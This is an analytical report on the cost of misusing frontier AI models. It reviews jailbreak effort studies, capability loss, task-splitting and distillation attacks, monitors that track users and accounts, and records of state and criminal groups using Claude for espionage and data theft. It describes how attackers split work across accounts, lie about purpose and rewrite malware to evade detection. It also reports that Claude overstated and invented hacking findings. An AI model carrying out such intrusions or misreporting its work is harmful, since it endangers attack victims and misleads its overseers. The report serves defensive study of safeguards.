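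The $14,200 bound thus applies to an attacker who never learns from a refusal, and a state service with 100 specialists has no reason to work that way. FAR.AI's tests also used single messages, sometimes with scripted follow-ups, and gave the models no tools, so they don't measure how hard it is to keep an AI agent working on a harmful project for hours.

### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses experts who adapt their attacks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, describes two tests that used requests about biological misuse. On the first model, the expert took ten minutes and only had to find and apply a weakness that was already public. On the second, the expert had to invent a new universal jailbreak, which took seven hours, about 40 times as long.

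The forty-fold figure comes from biology, one of the most heavily defended fields, and does not reflect an industry-wide trend. The institute often found it much easier to jailbreak models for other harmful requests, and some recent models were vulnerable to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find. Open-weight models took about as long to jailbreak as poorly defended closed ones. More capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak. In data from a public competition, general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes most of the difference to how much effort a developer puts into its defences.

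Seven hours of work is also inexpensive for the actors who matter most here. At $200 an hour, an arbitrary but generous rate, it costs $1,400, which even a lone professional hacker with RAND's $10,000 budget could pay. Skill is scarcer than money, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer, but a crime syndicate or a state can hire skilled people.

In 2026 the institute's experts needed about six hours to find a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. FAR.AI tried 1,500 variants on the same model that summer and found none. OpenAI may have repaired the weakness in between, so the results don't necessarily conflict. But an organisation that had seen only the FAR.AI result might have concluded that a jailbreak would cost a five-figure sum, even though a few people could have found one in hours a few months earlier.

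An attacker may not need a universal jailbreak. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that the auditors obtained a feasible plan from each in under 12 hours. Two plans were for a bombing and two were for an attack on the electrical grid. The auditors sought one plan from each system, which is easier than finding a technique that works across a whole field. The tests took place before the release of Fable 5 and its stronger classifiers.

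### Hours in public challenges

Public challenges produce much larger totals. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers* that outside testers invited by Anthropic spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version of its classifiers. None found a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version to the public for about a week and challenged people to get answers to eight forbidden questions. It estimates that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Four got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

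The institute's seven hours are one expert's time, while the challenge's 3,700 hours are the combined time of 339 entrants, including those who got nowhere and those who repeated another entrant's failed idea. The 500-fold difference therefore doesn't measure how much stronger the challenge's defence was. The challenge total averages about 11 hours per entrant, which is close to what the institute's expert spent, but most entrants failed. A small criminal group that hired one of them at random would probably have wasted its money, whereas a state could put hundreds of people on the task or recruit the one who succeeded.

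Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and pays prizes for successful attacks, ran a later, larger challenge from 16 to 27 November 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model's safeguards 157,308 times, or on 2.8% of attempts. Only 1,179 of the participants succeeded at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

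### Newer models

Gray Swan's own benchmarks cover models that came out after FAR.AI's July test. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since November 2026, single attempts succeed 1.4% of the time on chemical weapons requests and 2.9% on biological weapons requests. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the rates are 5.7% and 6.2%. These rates are low for a single attempt, but if attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 24 biology attempts on Astra or 11 on Gemini 4 Neon. Failures probably cluster, though, since a safeguard that stops one attempt is likely to stop a similar one. Getting past safeguards on one request is also much less than a universal jailbreak, so a model can fail to block a few per cent of attempts and still pass FAR.AI's test.

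A model can have a low break rate even when only one layer of its safeguards works. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested OpenAI's Astra before release with different layers switched off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), versions with full production safeguards refused every request in a test about evading screening. But an early version with the outer classifiers disabled rarely refused, which means that the model's own training added almost nothing on that task. An attacker who got past the classifiers on that version would have met almost no further defence, and a test of the complete product could not have revealed this. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every time.

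Measurements also go out of date even when the model's name stays the same. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models from ten developers respond to a fixed set of 542 biology prompts. Most scores stayed flat between early October and early November, but the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

That jump was good news for biologists, and it points to a drawback of safeguards that FAR.AI's dollar figure leaves out, which is that they can block harmless requests. A developer can make a model very hard to jailbreak by having it refuse almost everything. The index announced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tries to account for this by scoring both how well a model refuses harmful requests, including under common attacks, and how readily it answers harmless ones. If the index scored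 only refusals, a model that is useless to honest users could rank first.

### What a jailbroken model loses

Capability loss arises because jailbreaks often force a model to work in an awkward way. If the loss were large, safeguards would protect people even when they failed to block an attack, because the attacker would get bad advice. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in Anthropic's models. It tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards, on five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mainly about biology. The questions were harmless and the models would have answered them without a jailbreak, so any drop in accuracy was due to the jailbreak.

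The measure is simple. If A₀ is a model's accuracy without a jailbreak and A its accuracy with one, then

capability loss = 1 − A/A₀

A model whose score falls from 80% to 60% has lost a quarter of its capability. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking and used the best score each time, because an attacker would look for the best way to phrase a question.

Jailbreaking reduced the performance of Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, by 33.1% on average, and that of Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort by 7.7%. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 at that setting still outperformed Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five question sets, so an attacker would do better to jailbreak the strongest model than to use a weaker one that needs no jailbreak. The loss was generally greater on multi-step reasoning questions than on recall questions. On a set about planning DNA cloning, the score of Opus 4.6 at maximum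 effort fell from 97% to 73%.

Averages over 28 jailbreaks also overstate how much capability a competent attacker loses, because that attacker will choose the least damaging jailbreak that works. Most of the 28 no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, but automated search has since reduced the expert time needed to find ones that do. The strongest jailbreak in the study came from such a search. It got past the classifiers on at least 92% of 25 harmful biology prompts, and Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost only 2% of its capability when it was used.

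Jailbreaks reduced performance more when the model worked as an agent. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training 30 open-ended biology tasks that required it to use tools and delegate work to other agents. Its average score without a jailbreak was 58.6%. Nine jailbreaks reduced that score by 40% on average, with losses ranging from under 2% to about 76%. The state hacking group also wants a model that can use tools and delegate work, so jailbreaks might make the model less useful to it as well.

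It gives them little, because the 40% could be too high or too low. The researchers adapted the jailbreaks from ones written for single questions and didn't optimise them for agents, whereas a determined attacker would. Even the strongest jailbreak did badly, apparently because it interfered with the task instructions, which an attacker could try to fix. On the other hand, the agents kept lapsing into plain text that a real monitor would have flagged, and a jailbreak that stayed hidden throughout might do more damage to their work.

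If it is right, and the score is read as the chance of finishing a task, that chance falls from 58.6% to about 35%, and the attacker needs 2.8 attempts per finished task instead of 1.7. The extra attempts seriously hinder only attackers who can't recognise a good result. Zhu and colleagues conclude that safety cases should not count on capability loss, and that a developer who wants to claim it must test the particular model, jailbreak and task. Timm and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the loss disappears as models improve, which fits the question-and-answer results better than the agent results. The practical advice for developers is the same either way, because the loss is smallest on the strongest models, whose misuse would do the most harm.

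### From a harmful answer to a completed harm

Critics object that much jailbreak research counts answers that would help nobody, and Zhu and colleagues describe two versions of this criticism. Souly and colleagues (2024) found that many published attacks produced answers that appeared to comply but were worse than the model's answers to innocent requests. Yan and colleagues (2025) argued that many jailbroken answers are made up and pose no real threat. On this view, a count of successful jailbreaks may reflect lenient grading more than danger.

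Recent tests answer part of the objection. FAR.AI required specific, relevant details before it counted a success, and its graders wrongly rejected far more answers than they wrongly accepted. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the forbidden information its universal jailbreaks extract is about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would provide. These findings, together with the small losses on strong models, make it hard to argue that a universal jailbreak of a leading model yields only nonsense.

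But neither a detailed answer nor an accurate one proves uplift. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct, and the staff who labelled the 600 examples were experts in red-teaming rather than in weapons. FAR.AI also built the checklists from the answers of a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, and an answer passed if it contained half of the harmful details listed. An attacker could have got those details directly from DeepSeek's model. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) found that low-skill attackers got past that model's safeguards between 98% and 100% of the time. The leaderboard is therefore a sound test of whether safeguards hold, but a success on it doesn't show that the attacker gained anything new.

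Chatbot tests also leave out a great deal of the work needed to turn an answer into harm. Someone with a correct protocol must still buy materials, carry out the steps and avoid arrest. Less work remains in hacking, where the model's output may be a working program that needs little more than a target. A successful cyber jailbreak is therefore closer to a completed harm than a biological one, although developers have generally built stronger safeguards against biological misuse.

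Testers also differ from the attackers they imitate. They have the developer's permission, or at least its tolerance, and they don't have to hide who they are or worry about prison. Most can keep trying after a failure that would get a real attacker's account banned. These differences make an attack look easier than it is, but others make it look harder. An expert on a contract stops when the time runs out, while a state intelligence service can continue for a year, keep what it finds, and reuse it on the next model.

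## Experiments on misuse made of harmless-looking requests

In task splitting, unlike in a jailbreak, each request looks harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse. The state hacking group, for example, needs software that sorts a large archive of email by sender and subject, and a law firm preparing for a trial might ask for the same thing. A model that writes the software for the group does part of its work without giving a harmful answer. If enough of a project consists of such parts, a model that refuses every harmful request could still be useful to an attacker.

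### A strong model and a weak one

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) experimented with pairs of models. They argue that many harmful tasks combine a hard but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. A leading model refuses the harmful part and a weak open-weight model fails at the hard part, but an attacker with access to both can give each model the part it will do well.

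The researchers call a model safe for a task if it can't complete the task by itself, because that is what developers usually test. They don't require that a safe model never produce harmful output, because a spell-checker that corrected harmful text would then be unsafe. A new model that always refused harmful requests would count as safe even if people could use it to do far more damage with existing open models.

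The researchers ran four experiments. In two of them, on programs with a deliberate security flaw and on explicit images, they decided themselves how to split the work. In the other two, on hacking scripts and on political posts aimed at particular people, the weak model proposed related harmless tasks, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as a guide. The researchers also tested each model alone on the whole job, both in one step and in pieces, and the table gives the better of the two results.

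| Task | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed programs (Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus) | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Flawed programs (Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus) | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Hacking scripts (Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus) | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings (Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL-E 3) | 2% | 0% | 30% |

In the fourth experiment, GPT-4 simulated the social media users. The pair's advantage over the single models was 5% when the posts had to sway one user and 33% when they had to sway two at once.

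Newer models have long superseded all of these, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a pair could do today. The more important result is that success generally rose when either the strong or the weak model improved. Paired with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 13B produced a working but flawed program 4% of the time, and Llama 2 70B did so 43% of the time. Jones and colleagues expect the risk to keep growing as both kinds of model improve. They want developers to keep testing a model after release, because someone else's new model could make it more dangerous.

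On these figures, an attacker needs about 2.3 attempts per flawed program with the pair of models and about 30 with Llama 2 70B alone. The attacker also doesn't need to find a jailbreak, so the developer has none to patch. The attacker still has to split up the task and risks someone noticing the pattern of requests.

The evidence has weaknesses. GPT-4 graded the programs, another model wrote the tasks, and some of the researchers struggled to judge the results without a model's help. An attacker also may not have needed to split the tasks at all, since another team found that strong models released soon afterwards, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, don't refuse the paper's example tasks.

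### Questions that need a strong model

That team built a harder test, described in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025; first issued in June 2025 as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*). They found two faults with earlier tests. In some, an attacker could solve most of the tasks with a web search or an open model, so success didn't show that a leading model had helped. Others asked about dangerous subjects without asking for anything a model would refuse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in one widely used set, so that set couldn't show whether an attack had got past a safeguard.

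The researchers measure uplift as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where r_attack is the share of a set of harmful tasks T that an attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share that the weak model completes alone. To make this informative, they needed questions that a weak model gets wrong, a safeguarded model refuses, and a strong model without safeguards answers correctly.

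The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing multiple-choice questions to be harder and more dangerous, which produced 4,800 candidates. They kept the 4,042 on which several strong models agreed about the answer, and then the 1,227 of those that Claude refused. They then removed every question that weak models could usually answer, which left only 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity. They treated the answer the strong models agreed on as correct, so some of the answers may be wrong.

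The next table gives the share of the biology questions that attackers answered correctly. Each attack could call the strong model twelve times per question. The weak model, which split the questions and combined the answers, was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreak methods | Split into pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
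| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting a task into harmless-looking requests had its largest advantage over jailbreaks on GPT-5, which refused most often. The uplift there is smaller than the jump from 1.3% suggests, because refusals score zero, while the weak model alone scores about as well as guessing. The jailbreaks tested were published automated methods, and a skilled red-teamer might have done better.

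GPT-5 answered only 48% of the pieces, since they did not always look harmless enough. Splitting a task also caused some capability loss: on questions that a strong model was willing to answer, asking in pieces gave worse results than asking outright. An attacker therefore has reason to split a task only when the model would refuse the whole.

### Harmless answers as training material

An attacker can also use harmless answers for distillation. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, did this with harmless chemistry answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a version of Llama 3.3 70B that no longer refused requests. They then tested the open model on eight tasks about chemical weapons. If m is a model's score, W the original open model, F the same model after training and S the strong model without restrictions, the share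 of the gap that training closes is

[m(F) − m(W)] / [m(S) − m(W)]

Training the open model on the older model's answers closed 39% of the gap. Training on a similar amount of textbook material gave little or no benefit. Answers from a newer model, Claude Opus 4, closed 71%, so the method improves as newer models are released, even if the open model stays the same.

In a separate comparison, training on answers to harmful requests closed 51% of the gap and training on answers to harmless ones closed 34%, so refusing the harmful requests would still cut the gain by about a third. These figures don't measure progress towards a working weapon. One wrong detail can ruin a chemical procedure, and the main grading method caught only about half of the mistakes that the researchers planted to test it.

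Blocking more questions makes a model less useful to honest users. A demonstration system from Anthropic's work on classifiers refused 99.92% of the harmless chemistry questions, including one that asked for the easiest and safest chemical to make, so an honest chemist would have found it almost useless. But a different set of harmless questions still got through and gave the open model about as much help.

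### Monitoring a user or a conversation

If single requests reveal too little, a developer can monitor accounts instead. Experiments can test how well automated monitors do this.

Brown and colleagues compared a detector that reads one request at a time with one that tracks a user across requests. Their score is the probability that a detector rates a random harmful example as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard, a public classifier, scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on pieces of split tasks. After further training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.89 and 0.76.

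The user-level defence keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from a user's history and has a model read them together. With a larger model as the reader, this raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86. But false alarms still rose markedly when harmful requests were only a small part of a user's traffic. Each "user" was a random sample of 10 to 400 requests, and the method assumes that each attacker keeps one account.

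Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 set-ups for monitoring AI agents. Their transcripts include 582 harmful tasks split into harmless-looking requests, and 583 harmless counterparts. They let each monitor wrongly flag up to 10% of the harmless tasks. A monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful tasks, and one that read the whole conversation so far caught 96%.

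A 10% error rate is tolerable in a laboratory, but on a service with a million honest conversations a day it would produce 100,000 false alarms, far too many for people to review or for the service to block the customers involved.

The monitors also often raised alarms at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues count an alarm as well timed if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and before the attacker's goal is complete. The best set-up's alarms were well timed on about half of the split tasks, and nearly all the mistimed ones were early. Early alarms may be a less serious failure, since they can still stop a real attack. In a sample of 21 early alarms, only one came before anything harmful had appeared in the conversation.

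Pramod and colleagues also made versions of the harmful conversations in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. Most of the models they tried as monitors still flagged between 28% and 48% of these. The researchers treat such flags as errors because the agent did no harm. A developer looking for state hackers might want to know about refused attempts, but would need to handle those flags separately to keep them from crowding out flags for attacks in progress.

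These results probably overstate how well the monitors would perform in practice, because one model wrote every transcript and simulated every tool, and nobody in the main tests was trying to evade detection. The researchers say that good performance on their benchmark is no evidence of robustness against an intentional attacker.

### Monitoring across accounts

An attacker can spread work across many accounts so that no single account contains enough to look suspicious, as real operators had already done. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) reproduced this experimentally in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. The supervisor was gpt-oss-120b, an open model weaker than GPT-5.2. It had the overall aim and gave narrow pieces of work to copies of GPT-5.2, none of which received the whole task. On a set of difficult hacking exercises, gpt-oss-120b solved none by itself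 and between 37% and 40% as supervisor. A standard monitor, which checks one conversation at a time, caught this attack only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds.

Their defence groups similar conversations from different accounts as they arrive. Once a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the relevant conversations together. The researchers hid attacks in ordinary traffic and counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it.

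| Honest conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Honest conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81% to 87% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

The new monitor is better in both settings but still burdens honest users considerably. With 27,200 honest conversations and 272 harmful ones, an error rate of 1.5% means that about 400 of the honest conversations include a wrongful refusal. A commercial service would have far more honest traffic for each attack, and the researchers found that the monitor's advantage narrows as that ratio grows. Delay is a smaller problem, since about 99% of requests take almost no longer than with a standard monitor.

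Six testers who could see the monitor's workings then attacked it for two months, using 1,159 user identities. They found one weakness that delayed detection and another that caused false alarms, and the final design addresses both. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because testers reused variants of the same trick from new accounts. This makes it riskier for an attacker who has worked to find a universal jailbreak to spread its use over many accounts. Brown and colleagues concede that an attacker who tries very hard to avoid detection can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

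Defenses can work without account information. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares each request with earlier requests from all users and blocks it if it seems to serve the same harmful aim as one of them. The system caught at least one piece of about 76% of harmful tasks while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In one test, attackers got fewer than two answers on average before the first block.

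The 0.2% is not comparable with the 1.5% above because it is measured per request rather than per conversation. If the errors are independent, a customer who sends 300 requests a month could have up to a 45% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once that month.

Two of *TwinGate*'s researchers were less hopeful four months later in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The paper found that none of ten defences could both stop split tasks and keep wrongful blocks low when the service couldn't link an attacker's accounts. It concluded that developers also need measures such as reliable identity checks or a cost for each new account.

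### Why skill makes this route cheaper

The person making the requests has to know which pieces a project needs, ask for them in a usable form and notice when an answer is wrong. Suppose a project has 50 pieces and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. A novice who can't recognise errors has a 0.5% chance of ending up with 50 correct pieces. An expert using the same model at the same price per request, who checks each piece and asks again after a failure, needs about 56 requests on average to get all 50 right.

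Anthropic applies similar reasoning in its draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. A jailbreak scores lower on capability gain if the attacker needs expertise to tell good outputs from bad, because the model was supposed to replace that expertise. The scale separates hacking skill from skill at manipulating AI models. Finding a jailbreak mostly takes skill at manipulating models, which an attacker can buy or copy from someone else, while task splitting takes much more hacking skill.

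Models can supply some of that skill. Qwen2.5-7B split the biology questions even though it couldn't answer them. Some extra training on harmless examples raised its success rate with o3 from 52% to 69%. The supervisor in the hacking experiment couldn't solve any of the exercises alone. Anthropic concludes from cases it investigated in 2026 that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks.

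But the experiments gave the weak models help they might not get in a real project. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options, and the hacking exercises came with a tool that checked whether the supervisor had solved them. Real intruders often get similar feedback, because a login either works or fails. Someone following a biological protocol may learn of a mistake only after weeks in a laboratory, or never, so automated splitting will probably help novices sooner in hacking than in biology.

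The experiments were also much shorter than the projects that matter most. Twelve calls to a model can answer an exam question, while the state hacking group wants a month of work from it. A longer project gives the attacker more pieces to fit together and a monitor more evidence to collect. But Brown and colleagues found that splitting a question into more pieces improved accuracy and made each piece look more innocent. None of these studies shows which effect is greater over thousands of requests.

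Developers can also limit how much an attacker gains from harmless-looking requests. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories and aims to block the two most dangerous, which include writing malware and developing exploits. It tries to allow ordinary work such as debugging and log analysis, and to allow searches for software flaws only when other widely available models could find the same flaws. If the classifiers make these distinctions accurately, attackers could have found most of the hacking help that gets through elsewhere.

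The model would still save the state hacking group work. The group's own specialists can write the exploits and break into the ministry's network, then leave the email sorting and other routine programming to the model. A novice would have to ask the model for the exploits too.

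## Records of misuse by states, criminals and others

Developers' published accounts of the users they have banned provide most of the evidence on how many people use a given method of misuse, and how much harmful work they finish before the developer stops them. Experiments can show that a method works, but they can't provide this evidence.

### The 832 banned accounts

The largest such dataset covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses what the account holders used Claude for. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators. It banned others in the same period, but the researchers included only accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics and techniques.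 The dataset therefore over-represents accounts that were very active or left clear traces.

The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts: the threat the actor poses, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their parts. Someone who uses Claude to write working malware but hasn't yet attacked anyone might score 25, 30 and 0 on the three parts. Multiplying these would give zero, while adding them gives 55, so the account still registers as a risk. The score therefore ranks accounts by how much they should worry a defender. It doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, so a rise in scores doesn't show that damage has risen.

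The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. For it to explain all of the increase, Anthropic's chance of catching a riskier account, relative to its chance of catching a low-risk one, would have had to grow about two and a half times. That is a large change, but Anthropic did have a reason to improve its detection during the study. It discovered a major espionage operation in September 2025, roughly halfway through, and afterwards strengthened its classifiers for hacking.

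Activity implying that the attacker was already inside a network also became more common. Searches for user accounts there rose by 8.9%, while requests to develop malware and other tools fell by 12%. But better detection of live intrusions would produce the same pattern. Newer models may also have raised the scores by contributing more to the same requests, in which case the increase would be real but due to better models, not a change in the people using them.

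Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. About 69% used it to help develop tools, mainly malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole set, and Guru and colleagues found no better marker of a high-risk account than this use of Claude.

Technical skill was a much weaker marker. The researchers removed their rating of each actor's skill from the score and compared it with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest. The number of techniques an actor used was a similarly weak marker, with a correlation of 0.27. An investigator who knew only that an account belonged to a skilled hacker would have learned little about how much the model had helped or how much harm was at stake.

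Skill may still matter. All 832 accounts belong to people whom Anthropic caught, which could distort the correlation in either direction. If the most skilled people are seldom caught, the data cover a narrow range of skill, and its effect looks smaller than it is. If Anthropic catches skilled people only when they attempt something drastic, the effect looks larger than it is. The researchers also had to judge skill partly from work that the actor and the model did together.

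### Three operations

Individual cases give a better idea of effort and duration. Anthropic labels each group it investigates with GTG, for "generative threat group", followed by a number. The table compares two state-linked groups with suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it.

| | GTG-1002 | GTG-20006 | ShinyHunters affiliates |
|---|---|---|---|
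| Suspected backer | Chinese state | Russian state | None; criminals seeking money |
| Targets | About 30 organisations, a handful of them breached | More than 20 organisations | Many companies, and through them their customers |
| Published duration | Start unknown; detected in mid-September 2025 | None | About three weeks on one stolen key |
| What ended it | Account bans during a ten-day investigation | Anthropic's intervention, without details | Account bans |

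GTG-1002 targeted technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets, approved each move from exploring a network to attacking it, and decided which data to take. In one example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In an example of data theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes.

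If people did only 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because someone had to check Claude's results. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. The estimate also seems to leave out the work of building the software that coordinated the agents. That software was the group's main investment, since the hacking tools it controlled were mostly free and open source.

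The group got Claude's help by splitting up tasks and lying about the purpose of the work. This worked long enough to launch the campaign, but the volume of activity eventually exposed it. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second. Monitoring therefore worked much as its supporters expect, by catching a group that relied heavily on the model, but it came too late for the organisations already breached. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to those organisations on to other teams, and banning its Claude accounts could not revoke that access.

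GTG-1002 later received the maximum score of 100 in the study of banned accounts. It used 30 techniques, but several actors whom Guru and colleagues rated low-risk used at least as many. The researchers attribute its score to how it combined those techniques into an operation that Claude could run largely by itself.

GTG-20006 comes closest to the state hacking group that wants a month of work against a foreign ministry. It targeted ministries, embassies, defence bodies and drone manufacturers, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Martin (2026) reports in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic found its methods consistent with those of Midnight Blizzard, which Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group stole email from at least eight organisations and took more than 300,000 identity records from a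 North African government agency. AI helped at every stage, including sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The human operators mainly refined the instructions for the automated work.

The case also suggests that being discovered is now less of a setback for attackers. In the past, once a security company learned to recognise a piece of malware, the group behind it had to spend time and money replacing it. GTG-20006 had AI agents watch for detection, then rewrite and retest the malware until security products no longer recognised it. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back to defenders, although it says only that attackers can "in theory" now move faster than defenders do. It gives no figures for how long a rewrite took or how long the new version went undetected.

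Anthropic does not say how long the whole operation ran. The group spent several days analysing the software of a stolen drone vision system, so the campaign probably lasted weeks or more. In July 2026 Microsoft also described part of the campaign, in which the group attacked hotel Wi-Fi providers to reach travelling officials. Such confirmation is valuable because most published cases depend entirely on one developer's records.

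The ShinyHunters affiliates worked faster and with less planning. After breaching one software provider, an affiliate extracted data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. The affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, an attacker went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The operators typically set a general goal and left Claude to work out how an unfamiliar network was arranged, often without understanding the network themselves.

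During these break-ins the criminals also found their victims' API keys for AI services, which are secret codes that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks, broke into a French retail chain with its help and continued to attack an earlier victim, a nonprofit. At the pace of the 34-hour theft, three weeks is enough for about 15 operations of that size.

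Fast attacks are a problem for any plan that relies on a fairly slow response. Clymer and colleagues' example allowed a month to respond to novices, but a criminal who needs three hours to take over a company's systems would finish long before then.

### Stolen keys and accounts

Anthropic says an attacker can sell a stolen key, use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and hide behind the owner's name. The last two reduce different parts of the cost of misuse. If an attempt at a task would have cost $5 in fees, the attacker's only remaining expense is the labour of checking the result. And because the developer sees a known customer, the attacker may complete more tasks before anyone notices.

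Bans are also harder to use against stolen keys. Unlike closing an attacker's own account, cancelling a stolen key can interrupt an honest company's business, so the developer has to separate the thief's requests from the customer's. A French-speaking hacktivist exploited this in spring 2026 by using only stolen keys and mixing the traffic with that of the keys' owners. The hacktivist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks for a month, and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one platform for managing political campaigns.

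In every ShinyHunters case, the keys came from the computers of Anthropic's customers rather than from Anthropic. A developer with strong security can still lose control over who uses its models, because thousands of other companies hold keys and some leave them in public code or phone apps. One ShinyHunters affiliate used ten rented servers to search 1.8 million Android apps for credentials that the apps' makers had left inside.

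Google has found the same trade. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that criminals want logins for Gemini, Claude and several AI coding tools, and that some password-stealing programs now search for the files where coding assistants store their keys. Other thieves take computing power directly. In one intrusion, the attacker turned on AI services in a victim's cloud account and then asked the cloud provider for more graphics processors.

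Buyers of stolen access risk being cheated. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap Claude access, but sent its customers' requests to a different model, stole the customers' real Anthropic logins and sold them to other resellers. A criminal who pays for a leading model may get a weaker one and lose an account, so reliable access costs more than the price of a key on an underground market.

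A stolen key also gives access only to the models its owner can use. One financially motivated group took production keys from an AI vendor and then tried to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen methods, all of which failed. The case suggests that restricting access can keep out a capable criminal group, although a state service could have kept trying for a year.

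### What Google and OpenAI have found

Anthropic's cases come from its own service. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws both on records from Gemini, Google's own model, and on investigations by Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that helps organisations after a break-in. Investigators who work with victims can find attacks that used another company's model, or one running on the attacker's own machines.

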